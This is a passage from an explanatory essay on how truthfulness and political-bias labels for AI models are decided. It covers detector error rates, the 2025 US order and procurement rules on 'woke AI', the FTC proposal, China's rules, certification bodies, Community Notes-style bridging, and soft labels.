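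Comparing flag counts alone would not reveal this. Suppose each party makes 100 claims, of which 30 of A's and 10 of B's are false. A detector that catches 90% of each party's false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones flags $27+7=34$ of A's claims and $9+9=18$ of B's. It applies the same standard to both parties but flags A almost twice as often. To make the counts equal, the developer would have to let some of A's false claims pass or flag more of B's true ones.

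A fair test of a detector compares error rates, which requires labels that both sides accept. A tester can also check whether the detector treats matched claims alike, such as "Raising the minimum wage always costs jobs" and "Raising the minimum wage never costs jobs". But someone still has to decide whether the two claims are equally wrong, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether the detector is biased.

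### Truthfulness as a condition of US federal contracts

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, restricts US federal agencies to language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

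The stated aim of Trump's executive order on AI is reliable output. He was blunter at the signing, saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order gives three examples of failure, each of a different kind. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, in its images, which is a factual error. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races, which is unequal treatment. A third ranked avoiding "misgendering" someone above preventing a nuclear apocalypse, which is a value judgement that no document could prove false.

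The order also defines DEI to include both the suppression of facts about race or sex and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether employers discriminate, and how much, is partly an empirical question. A model that reported evidence of discrimination could satisfy the first principle and still appear to violate the second. The order does not explain how an agency should handle such a case.

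In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies judge compliance from what the vendor supplies, and the memo contains no list of right answers or test that a model must pass. At a minimum, agencies must ask for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks or test results, user guides, and a way for users to report problems.

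An agency that wants more can ask about many of the choices in the previous sections, including training that affects factual accuracy, tests with pairs of political prompts, and instructions to the model for handling information that is contradictory or open to interpretation. It can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with another country's rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own mandatory policy in May.

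Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the goal but objects that vendors evaluate themselves, often on benchmarks the industry built. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or before they extend them. xAI's 18-month contract for its chatbot Grok began in September 2025, so it could run until about March 2027 without those terms. Hickok and other campaigners had told the budget office that Grok repeated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust-denial talking points, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. If that account is right, the standard has so far had little effect on the product for which critics had the clearest examples.

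Hickok also argues that language models have no means of determining what is factual. This goes too far, because a model with a search tool can check many claims against sources, as several of the detectors above do. The criticism of self-evaluation is stronger, because a vendor that chooses the questions, the judge and the answer key for a bias test has all the influence described in the minimum-wage example.

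Companies objected from the other direction when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that companies found terms such as "unbiased AI principles" vague. A contractors' association added that firms reselling someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

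The GSA conceded much of this. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause mostly drops the phrase and no longer bans partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually, and must report within seven days any changes that materially reduce its truthfulness. But the government may still run automated tests for truthfulness, bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow.

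One day later, the Pentagon took the opposite approach. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memo in which the Pentagon calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract language to enforce the original principles. Buyers can adapt the wording to each purchase. By late 2026, a company could therefore face different definitions of acceptable output from two parts of the same government.

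### Beyond government purchases

The executive order advises the government to be hesitant about regulating models on the private market. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a wider policy covering what it calls the "suppression of accuracy". The FTC argued that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's output for undisclosed ideological ends. The proposal followed another executive order asking the agency to explain how the law applies when developers change outputs because of state legislation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

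Part of this is ordinary consumer law. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI products have no exemption from the rules on deception and cites earlier cases against companies that misrepresented what their AI could do. If a company advertises a detector as 98% accurate, a regulator can test that claim. It is harder to decide that a developer has steered a model away from accuracy, because that requires knowing what the accurate answer would have been. A chatbot has no natural state to compare with, because before its developer trains it to answer questions, it only continues text, including text that repeats myths.

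Critics attacked the proposal on several grounds:

- ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the agency misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.
- Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, points out that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and argues that it ignores Supreme Court rulings on free speech.
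- The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the claim that correcting discrimination makes a system less accurate.
- Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Their organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, filed its objections jointly with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future.

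Whether the consumer lawyers' objection holds depends on the case. Correcting a lending model that underrates reliable borrowers from one group makes it more accurate, but having an image model draw medieval popes as women makes its images less accurate. A rule that treats all such changes as departures from the truth will be wrong about some of them.

China puts political limits and accuracy requirements in the same rules. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers of public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Providers must also take steps to make output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could meet. The final measures also require developers to write clear labelling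 rules that comply with the measures and to check samples of the labels, so the state's standard applies when annotators decide what is correct.

A true statement about a politically sensitive event can meet the accuracy requirement but violate the political one. A provider that wants to keep its service running has a strong reason to label such a statement unacceptable. If that label is also used to train a hallucination detector, the detector will fail to distinguish false statements from ones the state prohibits.

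AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compares the US order to China's state-driven approach. Both governments do attach political conditions to a model's output, but the US order covers what the government buys, while China's measures cover services offered to the public. This difference would matter less if companies changed the model they sell to everyone in order to keep the government as a customer.

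European regulators tend to rely on the narrower idea of accuracy. Li and colleagues object that accuracy in practice means agreement with a dataset someone has chosen in advance, so a high score can give users more confidence than the evidence justifies. That is a good reason to publish how the dataset was made, but accuracy is still worth measuring, because a more accurate model would have helped the Norwegian user accused of murder.

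### Independent judges

Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and six colleagues proposed in 2021 that institutions should judge whether AI systems are truthful. Certification bodies would test systems, and adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements. Systems would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The team preferred this to a standard of honesty, under which a system need only say what it believes, because that standard would give developers a reason to build systems that sincerely believe convenient falsehoods.

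One suggestion for questions that the evaluators can't settle is to penalise overconfidence. Saying flatly that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment would count as negligent, but it would be acceptable to say that it doesn't seem to reduce employment much in most places and that many people disagree. This is a sensible way to treat an open question, but the evaluators first have to decide that the question is open. The penalty also gives interest groups a reason to keep disputing settled facts, because a lasting dispute would make a confident statement of the truth look negligent.

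Even the penalty involves judgement. A draft rule that the team left out of the paper raised the degree of falsehood to the fourth power, so one certainly false statement would count as much as 256 statements that were each 25% likely to be false. The team described the exponent as a best guess.

According to the proposal, political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. A trusted certificate could then do more harm than no certificate, because people who had learned to doubt chatbots would believe the approved one. The proposed safeguards are to have several bodies, or decentralised systems modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, though, as the proposal acknowledges, having more bodies also creates more chances for at least one to be captured.

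Whether several bodies are safer than one depends on how much power each has. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 30% chance of capture. If a model needs approval from all five, one captured body can block it, and the chance that at least one is captured is $1-0.7^5=83\%$. If users can choose which body to trust, one honest body may be enough, and the chance that all five are captured is $0.3^5=0.2\%$. The calculation assumes independence, which fails if the same government appoints or funds all five.

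### Agreement between opponents

Another approach accepts a verdict only if people who usually disagree both support it. Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X add corrections to posts, works on this principle. A simplified form of its model predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+b_u+b_n+f_uf_n,$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $b_u$ allows for generous or harsh raters, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale that captures the main division between raters. What remains, $b_n$, is the note's appeal across that division, and the system favours notes for which it is high.

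Suppose $\mu=0.5$, users are at $f_u=1$ or $f_u=-1$, and all are equally generous. One note gets a rating of 1 from the first side and 0 from the second. The model fits these ratings with $f_n=0.5$ and $b_n=0$. A second note gets 0.8 from both sides, so $f_n=0$ and $b_n=0.3$. If 90% of raters belong to the first side, the partisan note has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.8, but the second note ranks higher because its $b_n$ is higher.

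Training labels could come from the same calculation, so a majority on one side couldn't decide them by numbers alone. But opponents can share a misconception, just as the models in peer prediction can, and a true statement that embarrasses one side may never win that side's approval. The method would probably confirm the date of the 2009 wage rise but produce no label for whether the rise reduced employment. The platform's owner still decides who may rate, how much cross-party support is enough, and whether a single scale describes the disagreement. A single scale may not be enough in a country with several religious or ethnic divisions.

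### Keeping the disagreement in the label

A developer can also refuse to choose a winner. Munn and colleagues describe a list of "myths" about annotation by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, among them the ideas that every item has one true label and that disagreement is a flaw to remove. Instead of recording "true" because 54 of 100 annotators accepted a claim, a developer could record 0.54. A detector that gives the claim probability $p$ then gets the loss

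$$-0.54\ln p-0.46\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.54$. With the majority label, the lowest loss is at $p=1$, so training would push the detector toward certainty about a question that divides people almost evenly.

However, the result describes opinion, not a 54% chance that the claim is true. If 10% of annotators misread a question about the 2009 wage rise, the claim gets a label of 0.9, the same as a claim that 10% sincerely reject. Asking annotators to explain their answers, or asking the same people again, could help distinguish misreadings from sincere disagreement.

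Distributions still depend on the choice of annotators, since the 0.54 came from drawing 60% of them from group A. If the developer publishes the figures for each group (0.7 and 0.3), other people can recalculate the label for a different mix. But someone still has to choose the groups, and an operator who wants to flag answers still needs a threshold.

### Sources instead of verdicts

A model can avoid taking a side in a dispute by attributing each view to a source. "This study found that employment fell" can be true even if the study was wrong. The checker then only has to confirm that the study exists and that the model reports it correctly, which is a question of faithfulness. Under Vought's memo, an agency may ask about features that make a model cite its sources.

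When a model reports what each side says instead of judging who is right, the developer's influence moves to the selection of sources. A model that cites five studies on one side and one on the other makes the first side look stronger, even if it describes all six accurately. Giving both sides equal space can also mislead if nearly all the evidence supports one of them. A reader who asks whether the Earth is flat needs to be told that it isn't, more than they need a list of who believes what.

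Users could choose the sources themselves. One user might tell a detector to rely on a particular medical body, and another on a national statistics office or a religious authority. The US order leaves room for this, because its ban on built-in partisan judgements doesn't apply to judgements the user requests. Munn and colleagues similarly argue that the standard should fit the setting, since a novelist can tolerate inventions that a doctor can't.

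If users choose the sources, two people may get opposite answers, each faithful to its source, and a person who picks only sources they agree with will seldom see a correction. The developer still limits the user's choice. It supplies the default, which many users will probably never change, and decides which sources the system can read. Vought's memo describes customers' instructions as additions to the developer's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

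### Checks that nobody's opinion can change

In a few fields, the verdict doesn't depend on annotators. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, whatever the developer thinks of the theorem. Similarly, tests can check whether a program produces the required output. These checks can supply many labels without a panel or a human-written answer key. But people still write the formal version of the theorem and the tests for the program, so a proof can pass even if the formal statement is not the one they meant to prove.

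Later events can settle predictions in much the same way. A model might predict that a state's restaurants will employ fewer people a year after a wage rise than the day before it. Nobody knows the outcome when the model makes the prediction, so no annotator's opinion can affect the label. But someone has to choose the statistic and the date in advance, and official figures are often revised.

Later events also can't show whether the minimum wage was too low, which is the question people argue about. Even the effect of a rise is hard to determine. If restaurant employment falls, the wage rise may have caused it, or a recession may have. To separate the two, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the rise, and economists who disagree about the minimum wage often disagree about how to do that.
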